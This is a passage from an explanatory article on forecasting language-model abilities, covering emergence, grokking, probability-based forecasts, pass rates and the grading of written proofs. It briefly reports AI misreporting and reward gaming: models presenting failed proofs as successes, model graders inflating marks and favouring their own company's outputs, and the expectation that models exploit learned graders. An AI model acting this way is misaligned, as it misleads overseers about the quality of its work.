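Later studies looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's average loss on its training text with its results on 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

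On eight of the tests, results improved steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

For the two examinations, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Although this score is continuous, it stayed flat until the loss at which accuracy also began to rise. The Brier score improved earlier, which seemed to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but Du and colleagues found that even the improved scores were no better than guessing.

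A model's Brier score can improve while its answers remain no better than chance. Suppose a model always gives 70% to one of four options and 10% to each of the others, and its top choice is correct a quarter of the time. It scores 0.12 when that choice is correct and 1.32 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A smooth fall in the Brier score, like the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, is therefore not enough to show that a model is getting better at the task.

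This is good evidence that continuous scores do not remove every jump. However, Du and colleagues applied those scores to the examinations and not to the word problems, so the dispute over arithmetic remains open. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level.

Other sudden changes do not depend on a threshold between right and wrong answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists examples during training in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of models' text, such as word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training.

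A smooth curve can also hide sudden gains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory in which models acquire many separate skills, each suddenly, but at different times because some skills are useful more often than others. The average then improves smoothly. Similarly, a model might suddenly learn sums without carrying, then sums with one carry, then sums with two, while its average number of wrong digits on a mixed test fell gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends separating questions by difficulty and trying a continuous score before claiming that an ability is emergent.

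Researchers still describe the question as contested, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the most defensible position, rejecting both the view that all emergence is a mirage and the view that none of it is. Whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns it. For the multi-digit sums that started the dispute, the scoring rule explains much of the jump.

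### A network that learned modular addition

Jumps during the training of a single network are less in doubt. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) calls them well established and considers grokking arguably the strongest evidence. In grokking, a network soon answers all its training questions correctly but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly learns to answer those too. Schaeffer and colleagues were writing about differences between small and large models, so this does not refute them.

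In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The model soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach nearly 100%.

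The p-to-the-L formula can't explain this jump because each answer is a single token, so L is 1. A continuous score doesn't remove the jump either, because the loss on unseen pairs also dropped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for gradual change inside the network.

They found that the trained network adds numbers by rotation. It places each number on a circle, like a clock with 113 hours. To add 100 and 50, it turns the hand 100/113 of the circle and then another 50/113. This makes one full turn plus 37/113, so the hand points to 37. The network then compares each possible answer c with the sum of the inputs a and b by computing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The frequency k is how many times the hand goes round the circle as the input goes from 0 to 113.

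With k = 1, an answer off by one would get 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. The network instead uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 at once. With equal weights, the five waves add up to 5 for the correct answer but to about −2 for an answer off by one.

Nanda and colleagues used these waves to define two measures, which they could calculate at any point in training:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss after the researchers remove every wave from its output except those at the five key frequencies. It shows how well the rotation method works by itself.
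- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after they remove only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and mostly survive, so a rise in this loss shows that the network is relying less on memory and more on rotation.

They divided the training into three phases:

| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
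|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network first memorised its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 epochs it built the rotation method, but its results on unseen pairs hardly changed because the memorised solution was still interfering. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters to be smaller. Rotation needs smaller parameters than memorisation, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised solution, and the network did well on unseen pairs only after that.

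### Could anyone have chosen these measures beforehand?

Nanda and colleagues could define restricted and excluded loss only after they had analyzed the trained network and identified its five frequencies. They then calculated both measures for earlier stages of training. An observer at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. Even with these measures, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

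Researchers could analyse a trained network and use the resulting measure to monitor the next one, but this works only if the next one learns the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* describes two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", that transformers learn for modular addition. A measure designed for one may not detect progress towards the other.

Researchers can sometimes derive a progress measure from theory, without a finished network. Barak and colleagues analysed networks learning parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. They proved that training would strengthen a particular mechanism and based a progress measure on it. They could do this because they already knew how to solve the task, and Barak expects that knowledge to be missing for hard problems.

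Researchers can calculate the sum of a network's squared parameters without knowing what method the network uses. In the network that learned modular addition, this sum fell smoothly while the rotation method was forming, then sharply as the memorised solution disappeared. But weight decay shrinks parameters anyway, so a fall in the sum does not show whether a network is about to gain an ability, or which one.

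There is strong evidence that the measure reflects the finished network's ability, though this doesn't show that anyone could have chosen the measure in time. Removing any one of the five key frequencies made the network's loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Blocking only the internal signals that carry the key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

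The measures track the ability less closely during training. Researchers calculate restricted loss after removing the memorised solution from the network. The actual network still contained that solution, and it kept giving wrong answers for thousands of epochs while restricted loss improved. No link function could predict the actual network's accuracy at that stage from restricted loss alone, because accuracy also depended on how much memorisation remained.

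Large language models add further difficulties. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse one small network with one task, and they note that larger models use more and larger mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports some encouraging cases, including language models whose internal structures for grammar formed before their scores on a grammar test improved. But it notes that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, and that nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to the training of large models. The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer is much easier to obtain, since researchers can calculate it for any question with a known answer without analysing the model's internal structures.

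## Forecasting correct answers from probabilities

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, choosing one token and repeating. To find the probability of a particular answer, a researcher feeds the model the question followed by that answer and records the probability the model gave to each token of the answer. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. For example, if an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the answer's probability is 0.1. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the measurement takes little compute and has no sampling error.

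Researchers usually take the logarithm of this probability, which is −2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss that Wei and colleagues used in their arithmetic tests. The score depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so nobody has to decide whether 399 or 900 is the better wrong answer to 399 + 1.

### Why the logarithm improves smoothly

During training, the developer adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of each next token in a very large body of text. Log-probability is therefore close to what the developer directly improves, which is why the loss falls so smoothly as models grow. A fuller version of the earlier loss formula is L = cN^(−α) + L₀, where N is again the number of parameters, c and α are positive constants, and L₀ is the loss due to the unavoidable randomness of text.

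Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, extended this formula to whole answers. They assumed that L₀ is close to zero for the tokens of a correct answer and that the loss on each of these tokens falls at the same rate. The probability of the answer is then

P = exp(−cN^(−α))

The same form works with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in place of N. Suppose −log P halves each time compute increases tenfold:

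| Training compute | −log P | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

### The two-step forecast

A log-probability of −2 is not much use to someone who wants to know how many questions a model will get right. Google DeepMind makes this point in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: the nonlinear metric is often the one that matters. Forecasters therefore work in two steps:

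1. They train several small models, fit a curve from training compute to the log-probability of correct answers, and extend it to the model they plan to build.
2. They fit an S-shaped curve from log-probability to accuracy, using models they have already tested, and find the accuracy that corresponds to the predicted log-probability.

Meta used this method to forecast multiple-choice results for its Llama 3 models, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

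The link function, the curve used in the second step, magnifies errors from the first step where it is steep, so accuracy forecasts are least reliable there. Suppose accuracy equals 1 / (1 + e^(5(ℓ − 1))), where ℓ is the loss on the correct answer. A forecast loss of 1.0 gives an accuracy of 50%, but if the loss turns out to be 0.9, accuracy will be 62%. The same 10% error at a loss of 0.4 changes accuracy by only about one point.

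### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions seem the easiest case for this method, because a researcher can calculate the probability of every option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) described how the correct option's log-probability is converted into a mark. The exponential of the log-probability is the option's probability, and dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the option's share. The model gets the mark if the correct option has the largest share.

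The result depends on the wrong options as well as the correct one. In this example, the correct option has a probability of 0.30 in both cases, so its log-probability is −1.20 in both:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best wrong option | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Other two options | 0.05 and 0.04 | 0.05 and 0.04 |
| Correct option's share of the total | 44% | 34% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

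The probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model also gives some probability to text that is not among the options.

To measure how much this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve benchmarks. These included MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score at each stage correlated with the compute used to train the models. On ARC Challenge, the correlation weakened along the way:

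| Score | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Correct option's share of the total | About 40% |
| Brier score | About 40% |
| Accuracy | Fewer still |

These are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores, so taking the exponential doesn't change them. The large drop comes when the calculation includes the wrong options. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

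Larger models often give more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one. If the correct option rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while a tempting wrong one rises from 0.15 to 0.35, the correct option's log-probability improves, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that among questions with the same probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately, but don't know whether anyone can do this accurately enough.

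Part of the final drop, from the correct option's share to accuracy, is unavoidable. Even when size perfectly predicts the result, because every model above a certain size answers a question correctly and every smaller one gets it wrong, the rank correlation between the result and compute is at most about 0.87. It is only about 0.52 if just the largest tenth of the models succeed. This limit can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which happens while the score is still continuous.

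A forecaster may also need only the total mark, which is easier to predict than the mark on each question. Krajewski and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to predict accuracy on whole benchmarks from log-probability and other continuous scores. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation among their own models, all trained on the same mixture of text. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, changes in the probabilities of the wrong options don't simply cancel out over many questions, but their combined effect can still be regular within one family of models.

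### Pass rates over repeated attempts

For most mathematics questions, the model writes out a solution rather than choosing from a list of options, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. The probability the model gives to a reference solution may then greatly understate its chance of success, because it can reach the same answer in different words. If the reference is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, it gives the whole solution a probability of less than one in a billion, yet it might solve the problem almost every time.

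Researchers can instead let the model attempt the question many times. Each attempt samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ. The pass rate, p, is the share of attempts that are correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single question, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a pass rate of 1% gives a pass@100 of about 63%.

A pass rate is an outcome rate for one question, so it needs no link function. It can detect much smaller improvements than an ordinary test can, such as a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000.

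The disadvantage is that measuring a low success rate takes many attempts. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes 96 successes, as it did for fatal crashes, and therefore almost a million attempts. Unlike a driving company, the researcher can repeat exactly the same test as often as the budget allows.

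### GPT-4 and PassUntil

OpenAI published an early forecast of this kind in its 2023 report on GPT-4. It predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. The prediction was accurate but covered only a subset of the problems. OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest by difficulty, so the forecast did not test the problems that are hardest to predict early. Hu and colleagues add that OpenAI did not disclose its full method and acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities.

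Hu and colleagues tried to make such forecasts reproducible with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps attempting a question until it has succeeded r times, where r is 1 or 2. Its score is r divided by the number of attempts. If a question was too hard, they stopped after 100,000 attempts.

They trained two series of models on different text, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the pass rates of the largest model from those with up to 1.5 billion parameters. One version of the forecast fitted a single curve to the whole test, and the other fitted a curve to each question:

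| Test | Actual pass rate | One curve for the test | A curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (guessing a film from emojis) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first forecast with a curve for each question, which was off by 0.05% of the actual value. On Emoji Movie, the same method was off by 19%. The forecasts were also short-range, because the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. None of the tests was in mathematics.

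PassUntil scores also tend to be too high when success is rare, because a lucky early success produces a high score. For a question with a true pass rate of 1%, stopping at the first success gives an average score of 4.7%, and stopping at the second gives 1.9%. The method may therefore be better at predicting PassUntil scores than true pass rates.

On five of eight tests that asked models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, progress accelerated with model size faster than the formula allows. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to these results afterwards but did not forecast them.

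They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task and that its pass rate follows the best one. Progress would accelerate when a fast-improving mechanism overtook the one that had worked best in small models. The evidence is thin, since they showed only that a curve based on two mechanisms fits the results better. But if they are right, forecasters could miss a later jump even with perfect measurements of small models.

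### How often the forecasts succeed

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as loss on ordinary text fell. On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The 39% is the share of tasks that Lourie and colleagues called predictable, meaning that the results fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Other forecasting methods could have a different success rate. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden S-shaped improvements as irregular, although a forecaster with the right S-shaped curve might predict some of them. All 46 tasks came from one research project, and the same task could behave differently elsewhere. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge,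 changed direction in one project's results but improved steadily in another's.

Their most serious finding concerns the choice of text for measuring loss. They compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of questions about conversations, the models trained on one collection seemed to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. Two models with the same loss can have different chances of a correct answer if they learned from different text. This violates Prentice's criterion, with the training text as the treatment. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes more encouraging work from 2025, in which loss corresponded to ability across different model designs as long as the training text stayed the same, and calls this a "perplexity-capability correspondence".

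Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, kept the training text fixed and got much better results. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted accuracy Q directly to compute C with the formula −log Q = A / C^α, without first predicting log-probability, then used the fit to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In their comparison of methods, the direct forecasts missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while two versions of the two-step forecast missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to its second step, which magnifies errors from the first.

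GSM8K, the set of mathematics word problems, was the hardest of the twelve benchmarks to predict, and the direct forecast was off by 5.6 points. When fitting the curves, Krajewski and colleagues left out small models that scored within five points of chance, so their results don't show that anyone can forecast an ability before it appears. When they trained models only on general web text, performance on mathematics and code stayed at chance level even with more compute.

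More flexible methods may reduce the error further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's future accuracy from its past results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted how well the largest Pythia model would do on 128 GSM8K problems. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. Even then, the typical error in −log of the pass rate was about 10%. If the true pass rate is 2%, an error of that size could put the forecast as low as 1.4% or as high as 3.0%.

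Schaeffer and colleagues also tried forecasting from the probability of reference solutions. On GSM8K, the fitted link between this probability and correct answers was stable even when they used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the largest. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, part of the link was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute. The forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the link would hold if developers tried hard to improve the score. A developer could raise the probability of reference solutions by training on them, without making the model better at new problems.

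Their curve for single attempts at GSM8K levels off at a pass rate of about 14% as compute increases. This ceiling came from the Pythia models and their training rather than from the problems. The errors that Krajewski and colleagues report imply that their larger models averaged almost 60% on GSM8K, with a similar amount of compute and more mathematics in the training text.

### Hints for models that score zero

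None of these methods works well when every small model scores close to zero, because many different curves then fit the results equally well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Extrapolating from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models gave a predicted accuracy close to 100% for the largest, which scored 12%.

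To make the problems easier, they gave each model part of a worked solution, varied how much they revealed, and measured how accuracy changed. In another version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. They then fitted one curve relating accuracy to both model size and the amount of help, and used it to predict accuracy without help.

They tested this on the Delphi models, a series trained with the same recipe at different sizes. The largest, trained with 10²³ operations, scored 25.9% on GSM8K:

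| Forecast method | Largest model used for the forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 10²⁰ operations | 13 points too low |
| Standard curve | 10²² operations | 12 points too low |
| Curve with hints from a stronger model | 10²⁰ operations | Less than 3 points |

Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparison left out families in which every model scored above zero, so it focused on cases where the standard method performs poorly. Hints also require worked solutions to every problem. The Delphi forecasts needed repeated training runs, because the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 with only the original run of each model.

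van Adrichem and colleagues also tested whether log-probability could rank weak models. They took seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. Ranking them by the log-probability of reference solutions put about 14 of the 21 possible pairs in the right order. With another seven models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it got only about 10 of 21 right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Log-probability may track progress within one family and still be useless for comparing models from different developers.

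### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

The forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues and the Pythia study stop at the end of pretraining, when a model has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually train it further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This can greatly change accuracy, and the starting accuracy does not determine by how much.

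Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an average pass rate of 10%, but with 32 attempts per problem, A solves 97% of the problems at least once and B still solves only 10%. Reinforcement learning would therefore have correct answers to reinforce on nearly every problem with A, but on only a tenth of them with B. Pass@k for large k reveals this difference between models with the same single-attempt accuracy.

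Several studies support using pass@k in this way. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examines models trained on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. More passes over the same solutions improved their immediate scores but eventually worsened their log-probability on unseen solutions. This graded measure strongly predicted their gains from reinforcement learning and was a better guide to future accuracy than present accuracy was. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) likewise warns that a strong score beforehand does not by itself identify the best starting point.

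Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing successes more frequent, based on findings that the original models often match the trained ones when given enough attempts. But *RL Excursions* found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. A thorough measurement of the original model would reveal most of what the later model could do if reinforcement learning only made existing successes more frequent, but it could miss important abilities if reinforcement learning also creates new ones.

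Pretraining loss still helps predict a model's scores after further training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares 36 training runs after the models had learned from worked examples but before reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher, with a rank correlation of −0.92. The best-fitting curve explained only 70% of the variation in scores, so loss predicted the models' ranking better than their scores.

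Long reasoning makes the probability of a correct answer harder to calculate. A model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and its chance of answering correctly is the combined probability of every line of reasoning that leads to the right answer. There are too many to list, so researchers estimate the chance from repeated attempts. A model may also learn to solve problems in its own style, which can lower the probability it assigns to the reference solution even as its accuracy rises.

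Repeated attempts have a weakness too, because a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of getting a question right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Someone has to check the working to distinguish a lucky guess from a solution.

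## Written proofs: partial credit for reasoning

A program can guess a whole number from 0 to 999, but not a two-page proof. A proof is a written argument that a statement must be true, and it is correct only if every step follows. Since a proof can fail at one step out of many, partial credit seems natural, and mathematics competitions have given it for decades.

### Seven marks per problem

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school pupils, sets six problems worth 7 marks each. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) uses the same scale. A complete proof gets 7, and one with a small slip usually gets 6. A pupil who proves a useful intermediate result but can't finish typically gets 1 or 2. Marks of 3 and 4 are less common, because graders tend to decide first whether a solution is essentially complete, then take marks off from 7 if it is or add a few to 0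 if it isn't. This means the marks don't measure what share of the steps a pupil got right.

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows what earns credit. It asks for every positive integer k such that, for all positive integers n, the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n,0), C(n,1), …, C(n,n) is divisible by n + 1. For n = 2 the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, so 2 + 2^k must be divisible by 3, which happens only when k is even. This one-line check rules out every odd k, and trying a few more values of n suggests the correct answer, which is every even k.

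A program that checks final answers would give full credit for this guess. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, and a contestant who hasn't done that gets few marks.

### What a nearly correct proof is worth

Some errors in a proof take one line to repair. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². Neither factor is negative when x is at least −1, so the corrected proof works.

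Other gaps take much longer to fix. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and a reviewer then found a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor needed until September 1994 to get around it. For most of that time nobody knew whether the proof was nearly finished or had failed.

Counting completed steps does not help tell these cases apart. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone splits a proof of it into ten lemmas, or intermediate results, and proves the first nine. Those nine each cover one even number, from 4 = 2 + 2 to 20 = 3 + 17, and take a minute to prove in total. The tenth lemma covers every even number above 20, which is as hard to prove as the whole conjecture.

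A score that counts lemmas would give this attempt 90%. Checking each even number up to 200 separately would give 99 easy lemmas and raise the score to 99%, with no more insight into the problem.

Suppose a proof needs nine easy lemmas and one hard one, and a model has a 99% chance of proving each easy lemma and a 0.1% chance of proving the hard one. It proves 89% of the lemmas on average, but its chance of completing the proof is 0.99⁹ × 0.001, or 0.09%. If it always proved the easy lemmas, that chance would rise only to 0.1%, whereas doubling its chance on the hard lemma would double its chance of completing the proof. The p^L formula for sums assumed that all the parts were equally difficult, which is seldom true of proofs.

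Even so, an argument that leaves the hardest part unproved can be progress. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. That conjecture was still unproved, but Wiles thought it worth attacking and eventually proved the part he needed. The value of a reduction depends on whether the remaining problem is easier to approach, and judging that takes expertise.

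### From 30% to 98% on the USAMO

In early 2025, leading language models scored about as well as top human contestants on the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers. The best AIME contestants qualify for the USAMO, which requires written proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the 2025 USAMO problems, four times each. The four graders had been on national IMO teams or had reached the final stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each solution, giving partial credit for significant progress.

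The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 marks out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks.

USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the requirement to write proofs doesn't explain the whole gap. Better evidence comes from problems where a model's argument was better or worse than its final answer. On problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but gave its final answer as just 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. Models also spotted patterns in small cases and asserted without proof that they always held, which is often enough to get the right number.

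Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models presented every attempt as a success except two by OpenAI's o3.

Average marks can be ambiguous even when the grading is good. The best model averaged 5.3 on problem 4. It could have got that average with three complete proofs (marks of 7, 7, 7 and 0) or with none (5, 5, 5 and 6).

These results are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The improvement is too large to be explained by the yearly change in problems.

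The best-known results from the intervening year came from the 2025 IMO, where Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 marks, the minimum for a gold medal. The IMO's own coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its solutions, so its result is a company claim, although it published the proofs for others to check.

| Competition | Best or reported score | Who graded it |
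|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | 12.6 of 42 (DeepSeek-R1, May version) | Independent experts |
| IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 (Google DeepMind) | Official IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 (OpenAI) | Former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| USAMO 2026 | 98%, or about 41 of 42 (GPT-5.5) | A jury of AI models, then manual review by MathArena |

MathArena has also arranged official grading for two university-level contests. The jury of the 2025 Putnam competition in the United States graded six sets of solutions, knowing that language models had written them. The jury of Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition graded one set without knowing this, which better guards against bias for or against models. These contests have only 10 or 12 problems each, so *Beyond Benchmarks* uses them to track the field's progress rather than to rank models.

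### Can a model mark proofs?

Expert graders are too slow and expensive to mark millions of proofs during training. Petrov and colleagues tried replacing them with language models, which received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts' mark out of 42 | o4-mini's mark | o3-mini's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
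| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

When o3-mini marked its own proofs, it gave them about 22 times as many marks as the experts did. Inflated marks alone would be easy to correct, but o3-mini also ranked the models incorrectly. It gave its highest mark to QwQ, one of the worst models, possibly because QwQ wrote simpler solutions. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between o3-mini's marks and the experts' is about zero. The correlation is about 0.4 for o4-mini, but o4-mini gave solutions from OpenAI's models 41% more marks than comparable solutions from other companies' models.

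Those graders are also out of date. MathArena now combines the judgements of several models, because a single model may give higher marks to solutions in its own style. People then review every solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* still describes human marking as the most reliable method for written proofs.

### Rewarding each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to judge each step of a solution. An outcome reward model judges only the solution as a whole, and is usually trained on solutions labelled by whether the final answer is correct. Scoring each step could give a model something to learn from when it never reaches the right answer, and could avoid rewarding a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

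In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, up to the first mistake. A model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step of a new solution was correct, and the solution's score was the product of those probabilities.

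Multiplying the step probabilities means that one bad step lowers the score sharply. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.99 at every step scores 0.90. If one of those steps has a probability of 0.2, the score falls to 0.18, although the average over the ten steps is still 0.91. This guards against giving 90% for nine lemmas out of ten, provided the model gives the weak step a low probability.

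Lightman and colleagues tested the scores by generating 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and picking the highest-scoring solution to each problem. The process reward model picked a solution with the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different data, but labelling steps also gave better results in smaller experiments that controlled for this. The test counted correct final answers, so it doesn't show how often the chosen solution was sound throughout.

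Human labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2023) produced them automatically by stopping a solution after each step and letting a model finish it several times. The more often the model reached the known answer, the better the label for that step. This measures whether a step leads to the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time after a correct step, there is a 43% chance that eight attempts will all fail and the step will get the lowest label. A wrong step can get a good label if the model corrects the mistake later.

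The DeepSeek-R1 team (2025) tried process rewards and decided against them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels took too long to produce in bulk. They also expected the model to exploit any learned grader, which they would have to keep retraining. The team instead rewarded correct final answers and the required format. In a version trained only by reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

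This is consistent with Lightman's result, because the DeepSeek team agreed that process reward models can help choose among finished solutions. They objected to using one as a target in large-scale training, where the model has millions of chances to find the grader's mistakes. Final-answer rewards are hard to fool in that way, but models trained with them scored high on AIME and close to zero on the USAMO.

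### How a model learns to write convincing mistakes

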